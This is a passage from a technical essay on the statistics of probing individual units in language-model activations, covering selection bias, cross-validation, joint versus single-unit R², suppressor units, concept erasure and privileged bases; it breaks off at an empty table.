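The simplest remedy is to choose the best unit using one half of the texts and score it on the other half. With 250 texts in each half and no informative units, the best unit would have a correlation of about 0.24 in the first half and about zero in the second. But both steps then use fewer texts, so the search may miss a weakly informative unit and the final score is less precise.

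The two halves must also be independent in the way the claim requires. In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, who come from different sides of the neuroimaging debate, agree that a claim about a population needs different people in each half. Separate scans of the same people support only claims about those people. The equivalent for texts is a grouped split, which keeps related texts in the same half.

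Nested cross-validation uses the data more economically:

1. Split the texts into, say, ten outer folds and set one aside.
2. Run the entire search on the other nine, including any inner cross-validation, and choose a winning unit.
3. Fit the winner's slope and intercept on those nine folds and score it on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat for each outer fold and combine the scores.

Varma and Simon found that this procedure gave an almost unbiased estimate, and *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the idea to earlier work by Stone. However, *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* points out that the final score averages results from different choices of tuning parameters. Here, up to ten different units may have been selected, so the score measures how well the procedure of finding and using the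 best unit works, not how well any particular unit performs.

A permutation test instead shows whether the best score is higher than a search of this size would produce by chance. The researcher shuffles the dates among the texts, refits all 4,096 probes, records the highest score, and repeats this 1,000 times. Shuffling breaks any real connection between dates and activations but preserves the correlations among units and the outliers that make the formula unreliable. If the real best score exceeds at least 950 of the shuffled best scores, uninformative units would produce a score that high at most about 5% of the time.

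After each shuffle, the researcher must repeat the whole original search, including all 32 layers if the original covered 32. If the dataset contains many books by each author, shuffling books individually breaks up the grouping by author and makes the test too lenient. Russell Poldrack, one of the five researchers, prefers nonparametric methods such as this because they require the fewest assumptions.

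A threshold based on the maximum excludes nearly every false alarm, but it also excludes many weak but informative units, so it is too strict for counting how many units carry information. Using no correction is worse, since about 205 of 4,096 uninformative units would pass the usual 5% significance test. False-discovery control is a compromise that limits the average share of false alarms among the units that pass. The standard procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no greater than 0.05 × k/4,096. It then accepts the first k units. If 400 units pass, about 20 should be false alarms on average, though correlated units can make the actual number vary widely. The count doesn't show whether the 400 units all carry the same signal or many different ones.

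A unit can pass a permutation test or survive false-discovery control and still have an inflated R², because the researcher estimated R² on the same texts used to select the unit. Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues agree that such circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size, but they disagree about whether papers should report them. Thomas Nichols would allow them with a clear label, and notes that the bias shrinks to zero as the true effect grows. Edward Vul considers them uninterpretable because readers can't tell how inflated they are.

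### Would the same unit win again?

Even when the best score reflects real information, a different unit may score highest in a new sample. Suppose that 1,000 of the 4,096 units each have a true correlation of 0.2 with the date, and that their noise is independent. In a sample of 500 texts, the measured correlations scatter around 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the highest is likely to be about 0.34. If all the units were uninformative, the highest would reach 0.20 in only one search out of twenty, so a permutation test would correctly detect information about dates. But the top unit's R² would be about 0.12, three times its true value of 0.04, and a new sample of 500 texts would almost certainly produce a different top unit. A researcher who called the first one "the date neuron" would be singling out a unit that is no more informative than 999 others.

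If one unit has a true correlation of 0.8 and no other exceeds 0.3, that unit will rank first in almost every sample and its score will hardly be inflated. The stability of the ranking is therefore evidence about how the information is arranged across units. Researchers can measure stability by repeating the search on many random halves of the data and recording how often each unit ranks first, or how many units the top-100 lists share. For comparison, two lists of 100 units drawn at random from 4,096 share about 2.4 units on average.

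If the best unit changes each time the selection is repeated, that suggests redundancy only when the units do encode the information, because pure noise would also produce a different best unit each time. Redundancy is still possible when the same unit keeps scoring highest, since it may be only slightly better than a thousand others.

Genetics has a precedent in which the selected genes predicted well but changed when the selection was repeated. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, reanalysed a search for genes that distinguish colon tumours from normal tissue, with 2,000 genes and 62 samples. Three genes appeared to classify the samples with an error of 6.5%. When they repeated the selection inside each fold, the error was about 15% for sets of more than seven genes, which is still far better than guessing.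 They also note that with so many genes available, each repetition generally selects a set that shares at most a few genes with the original.

### Three rankings of the same units

The choice of top units also depends on how the researcher ranks them. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared three rankings, mainly on multilingual BERT, which reads text in both directions. They used the 768 residual-stream units at a layer's output to predict grammatical properties such as tense, gender and number. They covered nine languages, 13 properties and three layers, but only 156 combinations of these, because not every language has every property.

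One way to rank units is to train a linear classifier on all of them jointly and sort them by the size of their weights. The Gaussian method assumes that activations follow a normal distribution within each class. It starts with the unit that best predicts the property alone, then repeatedly adds the unit that most improves the prediction. Antverg and Belinkov's method, Probeless, doesn't train a classifier. It ranks units by the difference between their average activations for, say, past-tense and present-tense words, and adds up these differences if there are more than two classes.

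Probeless is the closest of the three to one-unit probing because it treats each unit separately, but it can still rank units differently. It does not divide the difference by the unit's spread, so doubling a unit's activations doubles its Probeless value but leaves its AUC unchanged. The weights in the linear ranking and every Gaussian pick after the first depend on which other units are in the classifier.

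Two random lists of 100 units from 768 would share 13 units on average, and three would share 1.69. The top-100 lists from the three methods shared more units than expected by chance in every configuration. This shows that the methods have something in common, but not that they largely agree. The linear and Probeless lists usually overlapped most. Probeless was also the most consistent across languages. Its lists for grammatical number in Spanish and French, for example, shared 70 units. The Gaussian lists for different languages rarely overlapped much.

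Researchers had usually judged a ranking of units by giving its top units to the classifier that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov argue that this confuses the quality of the ranking with that of the classifier. To separate the two, they gave both the linear and the Gaussian classifier the top units from seven rankings: the three originals, their reverses, and a random order.

In almost half of the configurations, every original ranking did better than the random one and every reversed ranking did worse, as expected. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of units. One classifier, the Gaussian in some configurations and the linear in others, was more accurate with random or even bottom-ranked units than the other was with its own top-ranked units.

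Antverg and Belinkov attribute the Gaussian classifier's wins partly to memorising which word has which label. Memorising helps most with parts of speech, because pronouns and other function words recur often. The classifier failed where few informative units had normally distributed activations, and there it was sometimes less accurate than always guessing the most common label. Its wins and failures are both weak evidence about which units are informative.

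Comparisons that keep the classifier fixed are more reliable. Both classifiers generally did better with a ranking's top units than with random ones, so all three rankings are informative. With only a few units, the linear classifier did better using the Gaussian method's top units than its own, but this reversed as the number of units grew. When Antverg and Belinkov instead altered the top units and observed the model's output, Probeless mostly did best.

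Fan, Dalvi and colleagues extended the comparison to six methods in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023), adding two other penalties for the linear classifier and a method that measures how often a unit's high activations coincide with a category. They compared each method's top 10, 30 and 50 units for categories such as parts of speech in BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and XLM-R. In BERT, the units chosen by Probeless overlapped by up to 66% with those chosen by a linear classifier that combines the lasso penalty (which favours a few large weights) with the ridge penalty. Units chosen with ridge alone overlapped with those from other methods by at most 29%, and random selections by less than 3%. The Gaussian method agreed least with the others. All three models date from around 2019 and have 768 units per layer, so these percentages may not carry over to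 models with several thousand.

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues used agreement between methods in place of a correct answer, assuming that units found by many methods are more informative. They acknowledge that a group of similar methods can outweigh a better one. If all the methods rank units on the same texts, they can also agree on units that scored well by chance, so the ranking still needs to be repeated on new texts. Agreement fell in the last layer for the two linear methods that use a lasso penalty, which Fan, Dalvi and colleagues attribute to highly correlated units. A lasso penalty tends to keep one unit from a correlated group and drop the rest.

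Fan, Dalvi and colleagues also found that choosing units well often made little difference. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a classifier on 30 randomly chosen BERT units identified parts of speech with an average accuracy of 81%, compared with 91% to 95% for the top 30 units from four of the ranking methods. With 100 units, random selection reached 92% and the rankings 95% to 98%. They take this as a sign that the classifier can memorise the task, but redundancy among the units would produce the same result.

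## How the scores of single units relate to the score of all units together

If 1,000 units each predict the year with an R² of 0.01, a probe on all of them together might reach an R² of 0.91 or only 0.02. The joint score can't be calculated from the unit scores alone because it also depends on how the units correlate with each other. A researcher can measure those correlations from the activations, without any labels.

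### A formula for the joint R²

Suppose there are so many texts that chance plays no role, and rescale the year y and every unit to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let c be the column of the units' correlations with the year, and let C be the matrix of their correlations with each other. A probe with weights w predicts w'x, which is shorthand for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … over all the units. Its mean squared error is

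1 − 2w'c + w'Cw

The first term is the variance of the year, the second is the gain from the units' correlations with it, and the third is the variance of the prediction. The error is smallest when Cw = c, so the best weights are w = C⁻¹c. Substituting them leaves an error of 1 − c'C⁻¹c. Predicting the mean for every text has an error of 1, so

R² = c'C⁻¹c

If some units are exact combinations of others, C has no inverse, but dropping the surplus units solves this without changing the R².

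When the units are uncorrelated with each other, the joint R² is the sum of the unit scores. Otherwise, the unit scores are not enough to determine it. Each score is the square of an entry of c, the unit's correlation with the target, so it lacks the sign. The scores also leave out C, the matrix of correlations between units, which contains almost 8.4 million distinct correlations for a layer of 4,096 units.

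Two units already show how much this matters. With a correlation of ρ between them, the formula becomes

R² = (c₁² + c₂² − 2ρc₁c₂) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose both units have a score of 0.25 and both rise with the year. Their joint R² is 0.50 if they are uncorrelated, 0.28 if their correlation ρ is 0.8, and 1 if ρ is −0.5. The joint R² also depends on whether each unit rises or falls with the year, which its score doesn't show. If ρ is 0.4, the joint R² is 0.36 when both units rise with the year but 0.83 when one rises and the other falls.

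With unlimited data, the joint R² is at least as high as the best unit score, because the probe could give every other unit a weight of zero. Any rotation of the coordinates leaves the joint R² unchanged but can completely change the unit scores.

### Many weak units

The formula is easiest to read when all d units have the same correlation r with the year and every pair of units has the same correlation ρ. Each row of C then adds up to 1 + (d − 1)ρ, so every unit gets the weight r/(1 + (d − 1)ρ), and

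R² = dr² / (1 + (d − 1)ρ)

If 1,000 units each have a correlation of r = 0.1 with the target and ρ with one another, their joint R² is about 0.91 when ρ is 0.01, 0.10 when ρ is 0.1, and 0.02 when ρ is 0.5. Adding more units would hardly help in the last two cases, because the joint R² can't rise above r²/ρ. When ρ is 0.5, that limit is only twice the R² of a single unit.

The correlation between units, ρ, arises partly because they all track the year, which by itself produces a correlation of r², here 0.01. Anything above that comes from fluctuations that the units share for other reasons, such as the length or topic of the text. Averaging the units cancels their independent noise but preserves these shared fluctuations, which account for none of the correlation when ρ is 0.01 and most of it when ρ is 0.1.

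Since R² for all units together can't exceed 1, the formula allows at most 100 uncorrelated units with a score of 0.01 each. If 1,000 units each have a correlation of 0.1 with the year, their average correlation with each other must be at least 0.009.

Neuroscientists call the correlation between units that remains when the target is held fixed a noise correlation. Whether it raises or lowers the joint R² depends on its sign and on whether the units move in the same direction as the target changes. If two units each consist of a signal with a variance of 1 and independent noise with a variance of 9, each has a score of 0.1 and their joint R² is 0.18. If their noise is instead correlated at 0.9 and both units rise with the signal, the joint R² drops to 0.10. With the same noise correlation, if one unit rises and the other falls, subtracting one from the other cancels most of the noise and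 doubles the signal, so the joint R² is 0.69.

Bejjanki, Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues (2017), in *Noise correlations in the human brain and their impact on pattern classification*, looked for this benefit in brain scans of 17 people who viewed faces and scenes. They measured noise correlations while people rested, so that the pictures could not produce them. They trained classifiers on voxels whose resting activity correlated strongly or weakly with that of voxels preferring the other category. Accuracy was higher for the 1% of voxels with the highest correlations than for the 1% with the lowest, and it rose steadily in between. Voxels with a strong preference for one category also tended to have high noise correlations with voxels preferring the other, so some of the difference in the scans could come from how well individual voxels distinguished the categories. But accuracy also improved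 with noise correlations in simulations that set the two properties separately.

### A unit that helps without predicting anything

Let unit A be the signal plus noise that has nine times the signal's variance, and let unit B be that same noise alone. The signal makes up a tenth of A's variance, so A's score is 0.1, while B's is 0. The difference A − B is the signal itself, so the two units together reach an R² of 1. In the two-unit formula, c₂ is 0 and ρ² is 0.9, which gives 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.

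B is a suppressor, a unit that predicts nothing alone but improves a joint prediction by cancelling noise. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same case in brain recordings, where one channel picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another picks up only the heartbeat.

More data would not improve B's score. A researcher who discards units with scores near zero before fitting a joint probe would therefore lose B and get an R² of 0.1. Perfect cancellation is unlikely in a real model, though. If B also has fluctuations of its own with a variance of only 1, the joint R² falls from 1 to 0.53.

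### Copies of one signal

If 100 units all carry the same signal, each with independent noise of variance 9, every unit again has a score of 0.1. Averaging the 100 units keeps the full signal but reduces the noise variance to a hundredth, 0.09, so the joint R² is 1/1.09, or about 0.92. The equal-correlation formula gives the same result, with r² and ρ both equal to 0.1.

In this example, all 100 units represent the same number, yet the score rises from 0.1 for each unit to 0.92 for all of them together. A high-dimensional code can produce nearly the same gap. Suppose the year is the sum of ten independent quantities with equal variances, and each of ten units represents one of them. Each unit then has a score of 0.1, and together they reach 1. In both cases the probe computes one weighted sum of the units, so its score doesn't show how many dimensions the units represent, and the gap alone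 isn't evidence of a complex code that exists only in the pattern across units.

The correlations between units are more informative, as the three cases show:

| Arrangement | Unit scores | Joint R² | Correlation between units | Noise correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 copies of the signal with independent noise | 0.1 each | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10 independent parts that add up to the signal | 0.1 each | 1 | 0 | −0.11 |
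| Signal plus noise, and the noise alone | 0.1 and 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |

The noise correlation in the second row is negative because, for a given total, if one part is larger, the others must be smaller. Real layers probably mix all three arrangements, and their units also share fluctuations from topic, style and sentence position, so the correlations can suggest the arrangement but can't establish it.

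### The same argument in brain imaging

Researchers often analyse the same brain scans in two ways. Voxel-wise analysis relates each voxel separately to the experimental condition, and multi-voxel pattern analysis trains a classifier on many voxels jointly. When an effect appears only in the pattern analysis, researchers commonly conclude that the brain region uses a multidimensional code.

In *What do differences between multi-voxel and univariate analysis mean?*, Davis, LaRocque and colleagues (2014) tested this inference with simulations. The pattern analysis was sensitive to how much an effect's strength varied from voxel to voxel, even when all voxels encoded the same linear relationship. The blogger Neuroskeptic points out in *fMRI* that imaging researchers already assume such variation in every experiment. Voxel-wise tests were sensitive to differences between people in a region's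 average activation, which hardly affected the pattern analysis. A one-dimensional code can therefore produce a significant pattern analysis and a null voxel-wise result if people differ enough in average activation.

The part of this argument about variation between people does not apply to probing a single language model, but the conclusion about dimensions does, since it also follows from the 100 copies, which involve no such variation. Davis and colleagues recommend tests that directly target the content or dimensionality of the activation patterns. Modell's search for several different functions of the release date is closer to such a test than a comparison of unit and joint scores is.

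*Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function* (Hebart and Baker, 2017) argues that comparing univariate and multivariate analyses is confusing because they differ in at least six ways. These include how many voxels they use at once, whether they treat the sign of a response as meaningful, whether they predict the scan from the condition or the condition from the scan, and whether they score the fit on new data. Some of these differences also apply to unit scores. If a researcher computes unit scores in-sample and the joint score on held-out texts, the gap between them partly reflects this difference in scoring.

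Hebart and Baker also point out that "univariate" often refers to a region's average response. A comparison with that average tests whether voxels respond uniformly, not whether the code is multidimensional. Suppose that 50 of the 100 copies fall as the signal rises. The average activation then contains no signal, although each unit still has a score of 0.1 and the joint R² is still 0.92. *Neural representation of emotional valence in human amygdala and surrounding regions* relies on this kind of comparison. It treats a multivariate model's advantage over the average across voxels as a prediction of population coding, but opposite signs alone would produce that advantage.

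Some researchers try to subtract the univariate response and check whether the classifier still works. Hebart and Baker distinguish several meanings of "subtracting the univariate response". Subtracting the average across voxels removes only a uniform response, so differences in how sensitive the voxels are remain. Subtracting every voxel's own difference between conditions removes much more, leaving the classifier only differences in variability.

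### When every unit score is exactly zero

If every unit's correlation with the year is zero, c is zero and so is c'C⁻¹c. A suppressor can't help, because no other unit correlates with the year. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved a more general version for labels such as "French" or "past tense". If every unit has zero covariance with every label, no linear probe on all the units can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction. This holds for every convex loss, including squared error and the cross-entropy loss used in logistic regression.

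The proof has two steps. The covariance of unit i with the indicator of label j (1 for texts with the label, 0 for others) is

Cov(xᵢ, zⱼ) = P(z = j) · (E[xᵢ | z = j] − E[xᵢ])

so zero covariance means that the unit has the same mean for texts with the label as for texts in general. If this is true for all units and labels, a linear probe's average output is also the same for every label. The second step uses convexity. For a convex loss, replacing the varying outputs within a class by their average can only lower the expected loss. Once the probe gives every text that average, it is a constant predictor, so the original probe can't have been better than a constant.

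Belrose and colleagues also proved the converse, that if no linear probe beats a constant on cross-entropy, then the class means are equal and all the covariances are zero. So with unlimited data, some unit has a nonzero score if and only if a joint linear probe can beat a constant. They used this result to erase concepts from a model's activations with the smallest linear edit that makes every covariance zero. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a later method, SPLINCE, that also preserves the activations' covariance with a task the researcher chooses.

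The theorem is about scores of exactly zero, but researchers measure scores that are merely low. If 4,096 uncorrelated units each had a true R² of 0.0002, their joint R² would be 0.82. Each unit's correlation with the year would be 0.014, far below the standard deviation of 0.045 expected by chance in a sample of 500 texts, so the table of unit scores would look like noise.

Nonlinear probes can also recover labels that the theorem rules out for linear ones. In an exclusive-or code, two units are each on or off, and the label is "yes" when exactly one of them is on. If the four combinations are equally common, each unit is on for half of the "yes" texts and half of the "no" texts, so each unit's covariance with the label is zero. A probe that can multiply the units recovers the label perfectly as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Gurnee and Tegmark's nonlinear probes did worse than their linear ones on dates,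 so there is no sign that a code like this matters much in how Llama-2 represents years.

The same example shows why the theorem requires a convex loss. Accuracy isn't convex, and a linear rule that outputs "yes" whenever x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.5 is right for three of the four combinations. That is 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for a constant, even though both units have zero covariance with the label. Logistic regression would not find this rule with unlimited data, because its loss is lowest when both weights are zero.

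Hebart and Baker give an example in which a fitted classifier exceeds chance accuracy although the two classes have equal means, because one class varies more than the other. If a unit's activations have a standard deviation of 1 for one class and 3 for the other, a threshold 2 below the shared mean classifies 61% of texts correctly. In a finite sample, the fitted boundary usually misses the shared mean, and any miss pushes accuracy above 50%. High accuracy from a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that any unit's mean differs between the classes.

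### When one unit beats the whole layer

With few texts, a joint probe can fall far below the floor set by the best unit, because it has to estimate a weight for every unit and each estimate adds error. For least squares with normally distributed activations, the expected held-out error, as a share of the error of predicting the training mean, is

(1 − R²) · (n − 2) / (n − d − 2)

where n is the number of training texts, d is the number of units, and R² is the true joint value.

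Suppose one unit explains half the variance in the year and 99 others explain none. With 150 texts, the expected held-out R² is about 0.50 for a probe on the informative unit and −0.54 for a probe on all 100 units. With 1,000 texts, the joint probe improves to 0.44, still below the single-unit probe. This comparison assumes that the researcher knew in advance which unit to use, so the single unit's score has no selection bias.

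When the units outnumber the texts, least squares has no unique solution, so researchers add a penalty, as in ridge regression. Bejjanki and colleagues had fewer training samples than voxels, and their classifier's accuracy fell in every case when they removed its penalty.

A ridge penalty can also lower the joint R², by an amount that depends on how the units carry the signal. The penalty affects the weights in the same way as adding a constant to every unit's variance. With a constant of 1, the joint R² stays at 0.92 in the example with 100 copies but falls from 1 to 0.56 in the suppressor example. The suppressor's signal is a small difference between two large, nearly identical fluctuations, so reading it requires large opposing weights, which ridge regression discourages. A penalised probe is therefore better at finding copied signals than signals that depend on cancellation, and a low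 joint score is weak evidence against a signal that depends on cancellation.

If a joint probe scores lower on new texts than one of its own units, and that unit was chosen on other data, the cause is how the joint probe was fitted. It may have been fitted on too few texts, or with a penalty that was too strong or too weak. The layer as a whole can't contain less linear information than the unit.

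### Why weights and unit scores disagree

One of the rankings that Antverg and Belinkov compared sorts units by the size of their weights in a joint probe. With standardized variables, these weights are C⁻¹c, where C is the correlation matrix of the units and c is the vector of their correlations with the target. The single-unit scores are the squares of the entries of c. Weights and scores rank the units identically when the units are uncorrelated, but the rankings can differ greatly otherwise.

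In the suppressor example, the weights are 1 and −1, although B contains no signal. Haufe and colleagues construct a case in which the uninformative channel gets the larger weight. Two classes have means of 1.5 and −1.5 on the first channel and equal means on the second, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. In their simulated data, the first channel's correlation with the class is 0.83 and the second's is 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

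The size and sign of a weight can also be misleading. Each of the 100 copies gets a weight below 0.01, although every one of them carries the signal. If two units have correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 with the year and 0.8 with each other, the second unit's weight is negative even though the unit rises with the year. The probe uses it mainly to correct the first.

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to convert the weights into an activation pattern, which measures how strongly each channel reflects the probe's output. The pattern is the covariance of each channel with the prediction. For an ordinary least-squares probe with covariance matrix Σ, it simplifies:

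Cov(x, ŷ) = Σw = ΣΣ⁻¹Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

The conversion gives each unit's own covariance with the year, which a researcher could have computed without fitting a joint probe. In the two-class example, it turns weights in the ratio 1:2 into a pattern in the ratio 1:0, which correctly singles out the first channel. One-unit probes therefore recover the joint probe's pattern, up to the scale of each unit. A researcher can use them to find where the signal is present and use the joint probe's weights to extract it.

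Activation patterns don't protect against confounds. Hebart and Baker describe a 2006 competition to predict people's experience of a film from their brain scans. The winning team's classifier used many voxels in places such as the brain's fluid-filled ventricles. Hebart and Baker suspect that these voxels reflected head motion and other physiological noise that happened to track the film. If so, the voxels may also have been predictive individually, and their activation patterns would have looked as convincing as their weights.

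### Predicting activations from features

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reverses the direction of the regression. Its "encoding probe" predicts a model's activations from known features of the input, and its score is the share of the activations' variance that it leaves unexplained. A feature's contribution is the rise in unexplained variance when the regression is refitted without it, so it counts only what the other features don't already predict. For example, if parts of speech improve the prediction only because they are a proxy for particular words, removing them makes no difference as long as the words are still included.

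They applied this to residual-stream units in the text model BERT and in versions of the speech model wav2vec2, each with 768 units per layer. In the basic speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. Yet removing the features for speech sounds raised the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker's identity. The contrast between probe accuracy and explained variance was sharpest in a version trained to recognise speakers. Ordinary probes could still identify speech sounds from its top layers with non-trivial accuracy, but those sounds explained a negligible share of the variance.

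In BERT, word meanings and grammatical features each contributed independently, with word meanings contributing more. This is evidence that probes for grammar pick up more than the identity of the words. The ranking is less certain, because a feature set's measured contribution also depends on its number of dimensions and its richness, as Shen and colleagues note. This gives a set of word vectors an advantage over a few grammatical labels.

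For a single feature such as the year, the encoding score is the share of a layer's variance that the feature explains. It equals the average of the unit scores, weighted by each unit's variance. Unlike the joint decoding score, it doesn't depend on the correlations between units, so a feature can be easy to decode and still explain little of the layer's variance. For the 100 copies, the encoding score is 0.1, although a joint probe reaches 0.92. For the suppressor pair, it is 0.05, although a joint probe reaches 1.

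A variable can explain the same small share of a layer's variance whether the information about it is concentrated in one unit or spread across all of them. Suppose a layer has 4,096 uncorrelated units with equal variances. If one unit has an R² of 1 with the year and the rest have an R² of 0, the year explains 1/4,096 of the layer's variance, and a joint probe has an R² of 1. If every unit instead has an R² of 1/4,096 (about 0.0002), the explained share and the joint R² are the same as before, and only the individual scores differ.

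## How the choice of coordinates changes unit scores

The units of a layer are one set of coordinates for its activation vectors, and infinitely many other sets describe the same vectors equally well. A joint linear probe can make the same predictions in all of them, but the scores of individual coordinates can change completely. One coordinate can predict a property perfectly in one set, while in another set the same information is spread over a thousand coordinates that each seem useless alone.

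### What a change of coordinates preserves

Suppose a researcher replaces the activation vector x with z = Ax, where A is any invertible matrix. Each new unit is a weighted sum of the old ones. A probe with weights w on the old units makes the same predictions as a probe with weights (A⁻¹)'w on the new ones, because

((A⁻¹)'w)'z = w'A⁻¹Ax = w'x

A linear probe can make the same predictions in either set of coordinates, so an unregularised least-squares probe has the same R² in both, on training texts and on held-out texts. A ridge probe's score can differ because its penalty depends on the length of the weight vector, which stays the same under a rotation but not when the researcher rescales the units. If the researcher standardises every unit before fitting, even a rotation can change the ridge score.

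Unit scores have no such protection. Take 1,000 independent units with equal variance, one of which carries the target perfectly while the other 999 are unrelated to it. The unit scores are a single 1 and 999 zeros. Now apply a random rotation with entries qⱼₖ, so that each new unit is

zⱼ = qⱼ₁x₁ + qⱼ₂x₂ + … + qⱼ,₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

The squared weights in each row of the rotation add up to 1, so the new units have the same variance as the old ones. The score of zⱼ is qⱼ₁², the share of its variance that comes from the informative unit x₁. The squared weights in each column also add up to 1, so the 1,000 scores sum to 1 and average 0.001, while the joint score is still 1. The highest single-unit score is typically about 0.012, which is lower than the best score that 1,000 uninformative units would usually produce by chance in a sample of 500 texts.

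The reverse rotation turns 1,000 units that look useless into one perfect unit without changing the information in the layer. The output of any joint probe is a coordinate in some basis, so any property that a linear probe can decode is "in one unit" for a suitable choice of coordinates. A claim that information is concentrated or distributed only makes sense relative to a particular basis, and it is interesting only if there is a reason to care about that basis.

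### Why the nonlinearity matters

The usual reason is that the basis is privileged, which means that the architecture singles it out, as the nonlinearity does for MLP activations. For example, a nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating (1, −1) first gives (1.41, 0), which the nonlinearity leaves unchanged. Because the order matters, no adjustment of the surrounding weights can undo a rotation of the MLP activations. The nonlinearity can also switch a feature on or off without affecting the others if the feature has its own unit, which favors aligning features with units during training.

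The residual stream doesn't pass through such a function. Layers read from it by multiplying it by a matrix and write to it by adding the output of another matrix. Rotating the whole stream therefore leaves the model's outputs unchanged, provided the same rotation is built into every matrix that writes to it and the reverse rotation into every matrix that reads from it. *ARO* (2026) sets out the conditions for modern transformers. All the layers, the token embeddings and the final output matrix must share the same rotation. The normalisation step, RMSNorm, allows this because it divides a vector by its root mean square, which a rotation doesn't change.

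In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that trained models don't fit this argument, which predicts that residual-stream coordinates are arbitrary and that a feature contributes only about 1/√d of its size to each of d units. In a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual-stream units reached extreme values. They also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for normally distributed numbers and higher for distributions with heavy tails. If every feature pointed in a random direction, the coordinates of an activation vector should have a kurtosis of 3. The measured value was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same vectors.

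They then looked for the cause of the heavy tails. A version of the model whose normalisation treats all directions alike had equally heavy tails. Rotating a finished model barely changed its loss, so numerical rounding errors were not an obvious explanation either. They also trained models with random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models learned just as well, but the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. A transformer therefore doesn't need special residual-stream coordinates, although ordinary training produces them.

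That left Adam, the standard optimizer, as the main suspected cause. Adam scales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so it treats coordinates separately even where the architecture doesn't. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that a model with 12 million parameters had no privileged basis in its residual stream after training with plain stochastic gradient descent. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proved that an update rule can't be equivariant to rotations if it applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the gradient. Singh also trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but had the weights inside their attention heads expressed in coordinates rotated relative to each other. The models in each pair stayed indistinguishable under gradient descent but separated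 at the first step under Adam, and the products of their query and key weights ended up 56% apart.

Singh's experiment concerns coordinates inside attention heads, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that location. Muon, a newer optimizer, respects rotations by Singh's test, and *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports lower activation kurtosis with Muon than with Adam on four of the benchmarks tested, but not all. Residual-stream coordinates may therefore be more special in some models than in others with similar specifications.

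High kurtosis shows that the coordinates aren't arbitrary, but a few extreme units can produce it, so it doesn't show that ordinary units correspond to concepts. Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, tested this more directly in GPT-2 Small. They divided the residual stream into blocks of coordinates, replaced one block at a time with its value from a different input, and measured how unequally the effects on the output were distributed among the blocks. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all blocks matter equally and close to 1 if one block accounts for the whole effect. They averaged it over five tests, which involved information such as the previous token or the last two digits of a year. The average was 0.21 for both the standard coordinates and a random rotation, and 0.71 for a rotation learned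 without labels. The model keeps these kinds of information in separate places, but the standard coordinates separate them no better than random ones do. Because the experiment used blocks, a few informative single units could still exist.

### Small circuits in MLP activations

Arora and colleagues compared coordinate systems on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Their comparison of MLP activations with MLP outputs is especially useful because a single matrix maps the activations to the outputs. Later layers receive only the outputs from the MLP, so the two differ mostly in their coordinates. The activations have a privileged basis, while the outputs are in the coordinates of the residual stream.

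They gave the model pairs of inputs such as "The parents" and "The parent" and measured how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". Each unit's attribution score is roughly

(xⱼ − x'ⱼ) · ∂m/∂xⱼ

where xⱼ and x'ⱼ are the unit's activations on the two inputs and m is the model's preference between the two verbs. They kept the units with the highest scores as a "circuit" and set all the others to their average activations. Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar performance. With a more accurate way of computing the gradient, about 200 neurons preserved the model's preference almost completely when Arora and colleagues kept only those, and removed it almost completely when they averaged out only those. They suggest the privileged basis as the reason.

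This is evidence about causal attribution, whereas a unit score depends only on how the activation varies with the label. The score therefore reflects the first factor in the formula and ignores the gradient. If a unit distinguishes singular from plural perfectly but no later layer uses it, its unit score is 1 and its attribution is 0. A unit whose activation changes only slightly and noisily can have a high attribution if the output is very sensitive to it. The 200 neurons therefore don't show how many MLP units would score well on a probe for grammatical number, and the count could be a few dozen or many thousands.

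### Reading categories from residual-stream signs

Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims*, by contrast, argues that the residual stream's standard coordinates already work as features and that learned rotations add almost nothing.

Nalagatla ran each vocabulary token through a model by itself and kept only the sign of each residual-stream unit. The test used 175 categories, such as animals, emotions and professions, with 50 hand-picked tokens for each. A unit's score is the AUC with which its sign separates a category's tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. Units that score at least 0.75 then each cast one vote on whether a token belongs to the category. The table gives the mean results for Qwen 3.5-4B, which has 2,560 residual-stream units and about 248,000 tokens. One minus the AUC is the average share of outside tokens that rank above a member of the category, and the last column gives this share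 as a number of tokens.

| Method | Mean AUC | Outside tokens ranked above an average member |
|---|---|---|
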